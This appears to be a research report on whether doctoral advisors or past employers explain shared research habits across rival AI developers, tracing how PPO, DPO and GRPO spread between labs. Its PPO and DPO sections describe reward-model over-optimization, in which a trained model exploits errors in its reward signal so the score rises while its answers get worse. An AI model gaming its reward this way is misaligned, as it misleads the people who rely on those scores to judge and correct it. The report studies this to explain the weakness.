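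Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, found a way to study influence in relationships that people do choose. They note that people choose each other for a few qualities without considering the rest. A young biologist might join a laboratory for its work on a particular protein and find out later that the professor files a lot of patents. Resemblance in qualities that nobody considered is better evidence of influence than resemblance in the qualities that brought people together. They tested this on academic biomedical scientists and found that advisors who patented passed the practice on to the scientists they trained.

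They dealt with the remaining selection in two ways. One was to estimate each young scientist's chance of getting a patenting advisor, and to give more weight to people whose match was unlikely. For example, if one student had a 20% chance of such an advisor, another had an 80% chance, and both got one, the first gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the second a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. After this weighting, students with and without patenting advisors look alike on the traits used to estimate the chances, though they may still differ on unrecorded traits.

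The other approach was to use an instrumental variable, something that affects which advisor a student gets but is otherwise unrelated to whether the student later patents. An example would be a laboratory that happened to have an opening in the right month. Differences in patenting that result from such an accident can't come from the student's own preferences. The method fails if the accident affects patenting in some other way, so it helps that the study's qualitative evidence led to the same conclusion.

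In machine learning, an applicant can learn from a professor's papers that the group works on robotics, but probably not how many repeated runs the professor demands before believing a result. If the professor's former students at rival companies agreed about repeated runs more than other roboticists do, selection would be less likely to explain that agreement than to explain their shared interest in robotics. An assessor should look for habits like this. However, filing patents is very different from holding a belief about AI safety, and a company's lawyers can quickly change an employee's patenting habits.

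### Students who succeed and move away

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate the effect of teaching from that of talent by comparing advisors with similar records. Their data cover 37,157 advisors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.17 million papers between 1960 and 2017. They put advisors into groups of six, matched on 11 measures including citations, number of students and university rank. One advisor in each group later won a scientific prize. Students who graduated before the prize could not have chosen that advisor because of it.

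Those students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves as students of the other advisors. After adjustment for citations, co-authors and other differences, the figure fell to 2.1. For election to the US National Academy of Sciences it fell from 4.4 to 1.4. (The adjusted figures are ratios of odds, found by raising e to the regression coefficient. For prizes, e^0.732 ≈ 2.1.)

The two groups of students got first jobs at universities of almost identical rank, which suggests that employers saw them as equally promising. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the others, but then they pulled ahead. If training is the cause, its effect seems to last well over a decade. But the early gap shows that the two groups were not alike in every respect, and an advisor who has become famous can nominate former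 students for prizes.

The students who did best had moved away from their advisors' topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that advisors pass on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to write down, such as choosing a problem or framing a question. Such knowledge is close to research taste and would explain how an advisor's influence could survive a change of subject. They did not measure tacit knowledge, but they call for others to do so.

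None of this shows that one advisor's students resemble each other. An advisor might make every student more successful by teaching them to trust their own judgement, which would leave them with fewer shared assumptions. This matters for frontier developers because a doctoral group is most likely to affect a whole company through a few influential graduates. If AI is like the fields that Ma and colleagues studied, those graduates may also be the ones who moved furthest from what their advisors worked on.

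### How far topics move after the doctorate

In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) followed topics over whole careers, using more than 500,000 mentor–mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they linked two papers whenever a later paper cited both, and treated each dense cluster as a topic. They then calculated the share of the mentee's topics on which the mentor had never published. A mentee who works on two of the mentor's topics and two new ones has a share of one half.

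Scientists whose research was moderately distant from their mentor's had the highest citation impact. Highly cited scientists often began in an area that was a sideline for the mentor and built their own program from there. Ma and colleagues found that more distance was better, but they fitted a straight line, which can't detect a peak at moderate distance. Both results conflict with the idea that successful students simply continue their advisor's research.

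Xing and colleagues limited their long-run comparison to people whose first paper appeared before 1990, so that each career could span 30 years. Frontier AI researchers have had much less time to move away from their training, but their field has also changed much faster. Many who wrote theses on robotics or games now work on language models, whatever their advisors did. Such a large change of topic is a poor indication of whether they still judge evidence the way they learned to as students.

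Later mentors also make the effect of doctoral training harder to isolate. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 trios of a trainee, a doctoral advisor and a postdoctoral mentor, mostly in neuroscience. They measured how similar the abstracts of each pair within a trio were, excluding papers the pair had written together. Trainees were more likely to stay in academia if their two mentors did dissimilar work and their own work resembled both.

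The postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral advisor. Each additional trainee per decade in the postdoctoral mentor's record was associated with 8.9% better odds of finding a permanent position. Similarity to the postdoctoral mentor helped to predict who stayed in academia, while similarity to the doctoral advisor added so little that the final model omits it. This is a reason to doubt that the earliest training always matters most, but it doesn't show that doctoral influence disappears, because the study predicts careers, not beliefs.

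Liénard and colleagues counted people as continuing in academia if they had trained at least one student or postdoc. A scientist who left for a company and never supervised anyone was counted the same way as one who gave up research, and frontier developers hire many such scientists from academia. The final model used only 2,109 of the combinations. The researchers excluded the rest because some data were missing or because the trainee had finished after 2007, which they judged left too little time to train others.

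They also found that a trainee's two mentors worked on more similar topics than random pairs of researchers did, even pairs equally far apart in the academic family tree. People seem to choose a second mentor who is somewhat like the first, or to find one through the first mentor's contacts. Graduates might select employers in the same way, so a habit that lasts ten years may have lasted because the person kept finding workplaces that rewarded it.

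Some students have more than one advisor from the start. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) followed over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and nearby parts of physics and chemistry, and found that those with several supervisors later trained more students of their own. Scientists whose supervisors came from different specialties were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. A researcher with two advisors, such as Chelsea Finn, may combine their approaches or reject one of them, so a shared co-advisor is probably a weaker link between researchers than a shared sole advisor.

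### Contact that continues

Researchers could also resemble their advisors years later because the two are still in contact. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* sorts computer scientists into those who stopped publishing with their advisors almost at once, those who tapered off over about five years and those who were still doing it after ten. The first group had the most citations. The study measured success, not resemblance, but a test of resemblance could use the same three groups. If people in the first group still worked like their advisors a decade later, continued collaboration could not be the reason.

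Graduates might still hear their advisor's views from mutual colleagues. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* reports that graduates often write papers with their advisors' collaborators without the advisor. In mathematics and computing, students of late-career advisors had 24% higher odds of doing so within five years than students of early-career advisors. A doctorate gives people contacts as well as habits, and those contacts can keep supplying new ideas, including mistaken ones, long after the training ends.

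### What is known about style, topic, method and belief

The evidence that doctoral training leaves a lasting mark is strongest for style. Researchers' style resembles their advisor's even after controlling for field, university and joint writing, though selection could explain some of the resemblance. For topic, the evidence suggests that researchers partly inherit their advisor's topics and later diverge from them, at least among successful scientists in fields other than AI.

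Much less is known about whether students keep their advisor's methods, such as how they choose baselines, how many times they repeat a run, and which tests a model must pass before release. The patenting study shows that a professional practice can pass from advisor to trainee, but it covers biomedicine, and patenting is separate from the research itself. None of these studies measured whether students keep an advisor's standards of evidence, and none provides data on beliefs, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use.

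None of the studies examines frontier AI researchers separately. No published study appears to have measured whether people at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind resemble their doctoral advisors in method or belief, whether researchers at rival companies who had the same advisor agree more than other colleagues do, or whether any such agreement fades with time.

Data to start testing this already exist. *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations* (Ke, Liang and colleagues, 2021) provides 743,176 mentoring relationships and numerical summaries of many of the researchers' publications. Volunteers contributed the relationships, so prominent groups may be overrepresented. *S2AMP* (Rohatgi, King and colleagues, 2022) provides 330,576 known mentor-mentee pairs and another 137 million pairs that a program scored for how closely they resemble mentor and mentee.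 Many of those 137 million are probably only co-authors. For example, the program finds 279 likely mentees for the chemist Leo Paquette, who supervised about 150 doctorates. It also misses mentors and mentees who wrote fewer than two papers together.

Publications provide limited evidence for such a study, because researchers at secretive companies stop publishing just when their habits might begin to affect a frontier model. An assessor could learn more from a survey that gives researchers the same set of ambiguous test results and asks whether each model is ready for release. The assessor could then check whether pairs who had the same doctoral adviser but work at different companies agree more often than unrelated pairs of the same age and specialty.

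Finding enough siblings is difficult. If unrelated pairs agree half the time and siblings agree 60% of the time, a study needs nearly 400 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finn's former students form only seven pairs at rival companies, and because some of those pairs share members, they provide less evidence than seven independent pairs would. A workable survey would have to cover machine-learning researchers in general, including those at universities and smaller companies. Researchers would then check whether the few siblings at frontier developers fit the pattern. Asking students the same questions before they join a doctoral group and again several years after they leave would also separate what they learned from what they already believed.

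## Following methods from doctoral groups into rival systems

The techniques that AI developers use can be traced through public sources. PPO and DPO, two common methods for training chatbots, grew out of research by doctoral students at Berkeley and Stanford, respectively. If rival companies use the same technique, former members of the research group that developed it may have brought it with them, or the companies may have read about it.

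### How to tell people from papers

1. Find the earliest date at which each developer used the technique. Publication dates can be much too late: *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a fix for unstable training that DeepSeek had already been using for about eight months.
2. Identify the inventors, their doctoral group and anyone they thank.
3. List the developers that adopted the technique and similar ones that did not, and mark those that employed the group's alumni before adopting it. (Companies also hire inventors because a method is already popular.)
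4. Compare how soon each developer adopted the technique and which details it copied.

| Evidence | Points to people | Points to papers or code |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Use before publication | Use only after publication |
| Early adopters | Mostly employers of alumni | No pattern |
| Details | Matching settings that nobody published | Matching settings from a paper or software library |
| Mistakes | A shared mistake found in no document | A shared mistake copied from a document |

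Code can spread details that a paper leaves out. *OpenRLHF* (2024) presents a free library that implements PPO training for language models. Two companies with no staff in common could end up with identical settings by using it.

Comparing early adopters gives weak evidence when there are few of them. Suppose seven companies adopted a method, and three of them employed alumni. The strongest possible result would be that those three all adopted it first. There are 35 ways to pick three companies out of seven, so this would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

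### PPO

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a method of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward. The program's policy sets the probability of each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The data for each update are collected with the policy as it was before the update, so they become unreliable if the update changes the policy too much.

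John Schulman worked on this problem as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how badly an update can turn out:

new performance ≥ estimate from old data − C × D

D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and it is zero if they are identical. C equals 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the most by which any action can be better or worse than the policy's average, and γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times M, so a program that followed the formula literally would hardly change its policy. Schulman and his co-authors, who included his advisor Pieter Abbeel, instead set a fixed limit on the average divergence, which they called a trust region.

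Enforcing the limit takes a complicated calculation. At OpenAI, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found a simpler way to discourage large updates, which is to maximize the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A is the advantage, or how much better than expected the action turned out. With ε = 0.2, clipping replaces any r above 1.2 with 1.2 and any r below 0.8 with 0.8. The formula then takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped values:

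| A | r | Unclipped | Clipped | Value used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gain from making a good action even likelier |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Full incentive to make it likelier again |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gain from making a bad action even rarer |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Full incentive to make it rarer |

In tests on seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, the version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. A version with neither averaged −0.39, because it did extremely badly on one task.

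The PPO paper has other links to Schulman's doctoral group besides the trust region. Schulman and his co-authors thank Rocky Duan and Peter Chen, who had written a 2016 paper with Schulman and Abbeel. For one of the older methods they compared with PPO, they refer readers to homework code from a Berkeley course. Researchers might learn during their training which methods to compare a new one against, though anyone could download this homework.

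Nicolas Heess and other DeepMind researchers used a version of PPO in a paper they posted earlier the same month. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits them with "distributed proximal policy optimization". The shared name makes it unlikely that they invented the method independently, and they probably learned about PPO from a talk, a draft or a conversation. This is evidence that people spread the method, but it shows the influence of doctoral training only if someone on Heess's team had trained with Abbeel's group.

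PPO later became a standard way to train chatbots from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes how contractors ranked the model's answers and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. PPO then trained the language model to maximize

score from the reward model − λ log(π(y)/π_start(y))

where π(y) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, and π_start(y) is its probability under the model at the start of this stage. The subtracted term is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from where it started, and λ sets its strength. (Most papers write β instead of λ.)

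According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), PPO was the dominant method in early large systems of this kind. Anthropic was using it by 2022, two years before Schulman joined. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so they could have learned PPO there or from the published papers.

### The weakness that PPO's adopters could share

A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people prefer. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and a model that learns from their choices will have errors of its own. Training too hard for a high score leads to over-optimization, in which the language model exploits those errors and its answers get worse while the score keeps rising.

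Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using one large reward model as a substitute for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, used PPO to optimize a language model against each of them, and tracked how the large model scored the results. That "true" score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

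where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The curve returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). If the formula holds that far, a model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best point loses everything it had gained.

The KL penalty in InstructGPT was meant to limit this problem. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model. They caution that this may depend on their settings.

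Newer models rely less on reward models of this kind. *ETR* (2026) describes a shift toward rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses fixed rules for reasoning tasks, and for general tasks it uses a model that grades answers against a rubric written for each prompt. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model being trained also acts as the grader. But a rubric is still an imperfect measure of what people want, so models could be over-optimized against it too.

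### DPO

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as InstructGPT, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the starting model. The best possible model for that goal gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_start(y) × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

where r(y) is the answer's reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Calculating Z would mean adding up far too many answers to be practical. But the formula can be turned around to give the reward:

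r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_start(y)) + λ log Z

The Bradley–Terry model, a common model of human choice, assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Z is the same for both answers, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it.

For example, suppose the starting model gives two answers a 50% chance each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and λ = 1. The best model gives them probabilities in the ratio e to 1, or about 73% and 27%. Comparing these with the starting probabilities gives the difference in reward, since log(0.73/0.5) − log(0.27/0.5) is about 1, so the language model can replace a separate reward model.

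For a pair in which people preferred answer w to answer l, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(λ log(π(w)/π_start(w)) − λ log(π(l)/π_start(l)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At the start both ratios are one and the loss is 0.693. If λ = 0.1, doubling the probability of w and halving that of l lowers the loss to 0.626.

Within about a year of DPO's publication, at least four developers reported using it or a variant of it, in *Zephyr* (2023), *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

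| Model | Developer | Date of paper | Months after the DPO paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Hugging Face | October 2023 | 5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek | January 2024 | 7 |
| Mixtral Instruct | Mistral | January 2024 | 7 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | July 2024 | 14 |

The DPO paper's three lead authors went to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines, none of which is in the table. The developers in the table therefore appear to have adopted DPO without hiring any of the three. An assessor should still check whether those developers employ other former students of the professors on the paper, Chelsea Finn, Stefano Ermon and Christopher Manning. The table can't show whether having an author on staff would have sped up adoption, because it has no dates for the companies that hired the lead authors.

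Llama 3's researchers also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power and gave better results. They modified DPO to keep the probability of preferred answers from falling during training, and cited two other papers for the technique, so even this change did not require anyone from Stanford.

Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training from human feedback, says in *Life after DPO* (2024) that DPO spread partly because it is "extremely simple to implement". But the formula alone was not quite enough. According to his *Lecture 6*, it took people until about the fall of 2023 to find the right data and settings. If a company that employed one of DPO's authors had found them by July 2023, that would have been evidence that the know-how spread through people.

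DPO's adopters could also inherit over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with human-written ones. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the curve well. In some runs, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

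Neither the loss nor the model's accuracy at identifying the preferred answer was closely related to the quality of its summaries, so a team that watched only these usual training statistics could easily miss the decline. But the 2023 paper had already listed over-optimization as an open question. Some of the same researchers published these results a year later, so a developer with no Stanford alumni could read about the weakness as well as the method.

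Researchers still use DPO, sometimes in new ways. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes work from early 2025 in which DPO training on weak data raised a model's score on grade-school math problems from 76.0% to 81.5%. DeepSeek, an early adopter, now relies on reinforcement learning instead.

### GRPO, a Chinese method built on PPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced DeepSeek's own version of PPO, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). PPO usually estimates the advantage with a second model about as large as the one in training. GRPO saves that expense by generating several answers to the same question and comparing their rewards:

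advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1, and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then clips the updates as PPO does.

The DeepSeek researchers cited Schulman's published work for PPO and for a formula that estimates KL divergence, and they cited the InstructGPT paper for a KL penalty. Their lead author, Zhihong Shao, trained at Tsinghua, and most of DeepSeek's authors have no recorded tie to a US institution. They did not have a team of Berkeley graduates, but they evidently understood PPO well enough to redesign part of it.

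GRPO came more than six years after PPO, though, and by then papers and free code explaining PPO were easy to find. DeepSeek's use of DPO within seven months is better evidence that a new method can spread quickly without alumni.

GRPO also shows how a mistake can spread through documents. Schulman's formula for KL divergence is

x − log x − 1

where x is the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) under the starting model, divided by its probability under the model in training. The formula gives the right divergence on average, but GRPO uses its slope to update the model, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the slope is biased. The problem therefore comes from how DeepSeek used the formula, not from the formula itself.

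Suppose the starting model gave a token a 10% chance and the model in training gives it 0.1%, so the ratio x is 100. If the model in training then produces that token, the original version pushes its probability back up with a weight of x − 1, or 99. DeepSeek's correction, published in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, reduces the weight to log x, or about 4.6. According to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), GRPO became popular because of its efficiency and R1's success. Companies that copied the original version could have shared the error without having a teacher in common. An assessor who traced the error back to Schulman's formula might wrongly blame his training at Berkeley.

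Another weakness is that GRPO usually gives a whole answer one score. As *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains, this makes it hard to tell which parts of the answer deserve the credit or blame. DeepSeek still used GRPO to train specialist models for V4, but it replaced a later stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns from a stronger model's feedback on them. One of the sources DeepSeek cites for this is a public blog post by Thinking Machines, a rival company where Schulman and Rafailov went to work.

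### What might spread only through people

PPO and DPO came from small groups at Berkeley and Stanford, but companies can use them without employing anyone from those groups. Rival developers' use of the same published method is therefore not evidence that their researchers trained together. If developers had all copied a fault from the same paper, hiring from a wider range of universities would not remove it.

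Doctoral training might instead spread unwritten research taste, such as which baselines to trust, which failures to look for and when a result is good enough. Some knowledge does go unpublished. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues say that one of their results contradicts "some other internal findings" at OpenAI, but they do not describe those findings. Employees could have taken them to a rival, but they would have learned them at work rather than during a doctorate.

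Researchers can also learn some of this judgement from papers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's report on R1 describes two approaches that failed and explains why the team dropped them. Before attributing a shared habit to doctoral training, an assessor should check whether it appears in a paper, course or piece of code that both companies could have used.

One way to test this is to look at the decline in quality partway through DPO training, which Rafailov and his co-authors reported in June 2024. An assessor with access to internal records could check which developers were already testing answer quality partway through training before then, and whether they employed anyone from the Stanford group at the time. If only developers with the group's alumni ran such tests, the alumni probably brought the habit with them. The same pattern after June 2024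 would be much weaker evidence, because by then anyone could have read about the problem.

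## Comparing doctoral training with later moves between employers

Any company can copy a published method, so the most important thing researchers bring to a company is judgement that nobody writes down. A researcher might learn that judgement in a doctoral group or a few years later at Google or OpenAI. Researchers at rival companies share past employers far more often than they share advisors, so the past employer is probably the more important link for a typical researcher. Doctoral training could matter more if a few leaders set each company's direction and those leaders had the same advisor.

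### How much researchers move

Business Insider analyzed OpenAI's hiring with data from Live Data Technologies, a company that tracks careers, and several websites have repeated the results. Briefly reports that Google supplied about a quarter of OpenAI's hires, and that Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together supplied nearly half of the hires of the past three years. Yu, in *Careers at OpenAI*, gives the sample as 1,300 LinkedIn profiles from January 2023 to March 2026, but attributes "nearly half" to Meta, Apple and Microsoft without Google, which would bring the four companies' share to almost three quarters. This is probably a copying error, so it is worth checking Business Insider's article before relying on any of these figures. The figures also cover all hires, not just researchers.

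TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026) puts the average tenure of OpenAI's US employees at about 16 months. Rapid hiring lowers this average even if nobody leaves. If a company grows at a steady rate and keeps all its employees, their average tenure is one divided by the continuous growth rate. A company that quadruples in 38 months, roughly as OpenAI did, would have an average tenure of 38/ln 4, or about 27 months. At 90% a year, the growth that TrueUp listed for the year to July 2026, the average would be 12/ln 1.9, or about 19 months. Growth alone could therefore explain most of the short tenure. In 2024, Sherwood News found that the vast majority of the 702 employees who had signed a 2023 letter supporting Sam Altman were still at OpenAI.

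People leaving OpenAI have gone to more than 150 companies since 2023, according to TalentProfile, and only Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines have each received more than 15 of them. Direct moves between frontier developers attract much more attention. Three founders of Thinking Machines went back to OpenAI in January 2026 (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). By August, two of them had moved again, one to Google DeepMind and one to Meta, according to Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026). That list has only 41 direct moves among seven developers in 20 months, 24 of them to Meta, but software compiled it from press reports, so it must leave out many researchers whom no journalist wrote about.

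In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied moves on a much larger scale. They started with about 535 million employment records and counted a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They recorded a link between two companies when somebody left an AI-related job at one for a job at the other. They did this for every year from 2010 to 2022, separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

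AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The share of AI workers changing employers who went to the top tenth of companies rose from 55.8% to 73.0%, while the share for other workers stayed near 83%. In the United States, companies' new AI hires increased slightly more than in proportion to their past AI hires. If one company had hired twice as many AI workers as another in the past, the fitted model predicts about 2.06 times as many new hires (2^1.046).

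But the companies in the core kept changing. Li and colleagues defined the core as the top tenth of companies by PageRank, a score that is high for companies that hire from other high-scoring companies. On average, 72.6% of the American core companies stayed in the core from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. If frontier developers are similar, the employers their researchers have in common may change much faster than the leading universities do.

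The study covers only publicly traded companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic in those years. It also defines AI jobs so broadly that Walmart and General Motors are in the American top ten. It is therefore evidence about the general market for AI workers, which may differ from the market for a few hundred frontier researchers.

Geography also limits moves between employers. Kahn and Goldman note in Fortune that Chinese developers do not compete for the same talent as the leading American ones. Such moves are therefore not much better than shared advisors at explaining a fault in both DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models.

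### How many pairs share an employer

Suppose a quarter of OpenAI's researchers came from Google, in line with its hires in general. If one researcher is drawn at random from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind, there is a 25% chance that both have worked for Google, because everyone at Google DeepMind works for Google. If the second researcher instead comes from a third company that also took a quarter of its researchers from Google, the chance is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. If Meta, Apple and Microsoft each also supplied about 8% of the researchers at both OpenAI and the third company, the chance that the two researchers came from the same one of these four employers is about 8%.

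Shared advisors are much rarer. Chelsea Finn's group was the best connected in the table of links between rivals, yet her former students form only three pairs between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or about 0.002% of all possible pairs.

However, having worked for Google is a very loose link between two people. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so two former employees may have worked on unrelated products in different decades. Two students of one professor are more likely to have had the same person criticize their drafts. A fairer comparison would count only people who worked in the same research division in the same years, which would give a figure well below 25%.

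### A worked comparison

The average contribution of a link is the share of pairs that have it multiplied by how alike it makes them. Suppose one researcher at each of two rival companies, picked at random, has to decide whether an ambiguous test result is good enough to release a model. A correlation of 0 means that one researcher's judgement is no guide to the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always lean the same way. All the numbers in this table are invented:

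| Link | Correlation between linked researchers | Share of cross-company pairs | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advisor | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| Same past employer | 0.1 | 25% | 0.025 |

Past employers contribute ten times as much as doctoral training, although each link is only a fifth as strong. The example favors doctoral training, because 0.5% is more than 200 times the share that Finn's group accounts for. Even if academic siblings agreed perfectly, they would contribute only 0.005. Former colleagues would contribute more than that if their correlation were above 0.02.

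Companies often make such decisions in groups, which makes both contributions larger. Individual quirks tend to cancel out in a group while shared habits remain, so weak correlations between individuals can produce a strong correlation between companies. If 100 researchers at each company have an equal say, and two researchers at the same company correlate at 0.05 on average, the variance of the group's average judgement is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.06. Dividing each contribution by this variance gives correlations between the two companies' decisions of about 0.04 from shared advisors and 0.42 from shared employers, so the ratio is still ten to one.

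The result changes if only a few leaders make the release decisions. Suppose each company has three such leaders, one of them chosen at random to make each decision, and one leader at each company trained under the same advisor. Then one of the nine cross-company pairs had the same advisor, so shared advisors contribute 0.5/9, or about 0.056. If a quarter of the pairs have a past employer in common, shared employers still contribute 0.025, so doctoral training now matters more than twice as much as past employers.

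If leaders make some of the decisions and the wider research staff make the rest, the two influences are equal when the leaders' share is about 42%:

0.42 × 0.056 + 0.58 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.025

But leaders may also share past employers more often than other researchers do. In *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, Pasricha repeatedly found Google in the work histories of leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. If all nine pairs of leaders in the example had worked there, employers would contribute 0.1, again more than doctoral training. An assessor therefore has to identify who makes the decisions and look up both their advisors and their past employers, which is much less work than tracing every researcher.

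### What people carry with them

Doctoral training comes first and lasts longer than many jobs. A student spends five or six years under one advisor, often before forming firm views about research. But a later employer can change what a researcher does. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades by linking their papers to census employment records. After a permanent move from a university to a company, researchers published 65% fewer papers a year on average and received 530% more patents. So a habit that every doctoral student learns, publishing, weakened after the move. Still, a company can stop its researchers from publishing without changing their views on what makes a result convincing.

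Manzo found some evidence that a resemblance in writing style from doctoral training lasts into later papers. No one seems to have similarly measured how long researchers keep resembling their former colleagues.

Researchers often bring more specific knowledge from an employer than from their doctoral training. In the months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, OpenAI hired at least five Google AI employees who were instrumental in getting the chatbot ready, a person with knowledge of the matter told The Information. Li and colleagues summarize earlier research on "learning by hiring", which found that new employees can bring knowledge from one company to another, but that how much they bring depends on the circumstances of the move.

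The law is one of those circumstances. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires. The threat of a lawsuit might stop people from passing on designs or data, but it will hardly stop them from applying the standards of evidence they learned from an advisor or a colleague.

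A company that wanted to avoid links with its rivals would find it much harder to exclude people who had worked for them than people who shared a doctoral advisor with their researchers. If OpenAI had refused to hire from Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft, it would have lost nearly half of its recent hires. It would have lost very few by excluding people who shared an advisor with rivals' researchers. The difference is smaller for existing staff. A new testing procedure can replace a bad habit from graduate school or a previous job if somebody notices the habit. Colleagues who trained elsewhere are more likely to notice a habit from graduate school, but they may miss one from Google if they worked there too.

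### How doctoral ties lead to shared employers

In 2013, Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a startup that he had built out of his Toronto lab and joined the company with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Akcigit and colleagues treat this as the start of a wider movement from universities to companies. It also shows how members of a research group can become coworkers at a company. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. George Dahl, another of Hinton's doctoral students, also worked at Google. If Sutskever and Dahl judged a result in the same way, the reason could be their training in Toronto, their work at Google or both.

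Not every group of researchers who change employers together formed during a doctorate. The Decoder reported that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai went from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Meta. An assessor would need to know who recommended whom, and companies that pay employees for referrals should have records of this.

When a doctoral tie leads to a shared job, the size of the doctoral effect depends on the question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sharing an advisor makes two researchers 4 percentage points more likely to agree. It also raises their chance of having shared an employer from 25% to 60%, and sharing an employer adds another 10 points. Siblings then agree more often than unrelated researchers by

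4 + (0.60 − 0.25) × 10 = 7.5 points

Holding employers constant gives an estimate of 4 points for the effect of doctoral training alone. Without that control, the estimate is 7.5 points, which also includes the effect of jobs that people found through their doctoral group. The larger estimate is more relevant to a company deciding whether to recruit from more groups, because wider recruitment could weaken the links formed through both training and later jobs.

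Comparing only researchers at the same employer can also hide part of the effect of doctoral training. Some people join a company because a former lab mate works there, and others because they already agree with its approach. Unrelated colleagues there may therefore be unusually alike, so academic siblings would stand out less next to them than next to unrelated researchers in general.

### When professors join companies

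At least 22 professors left for AI companies or took leave to join them in 2026, according to press reports. 张 names several in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois, who both joined Meta in July. The Atlantic roughly counted at least 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

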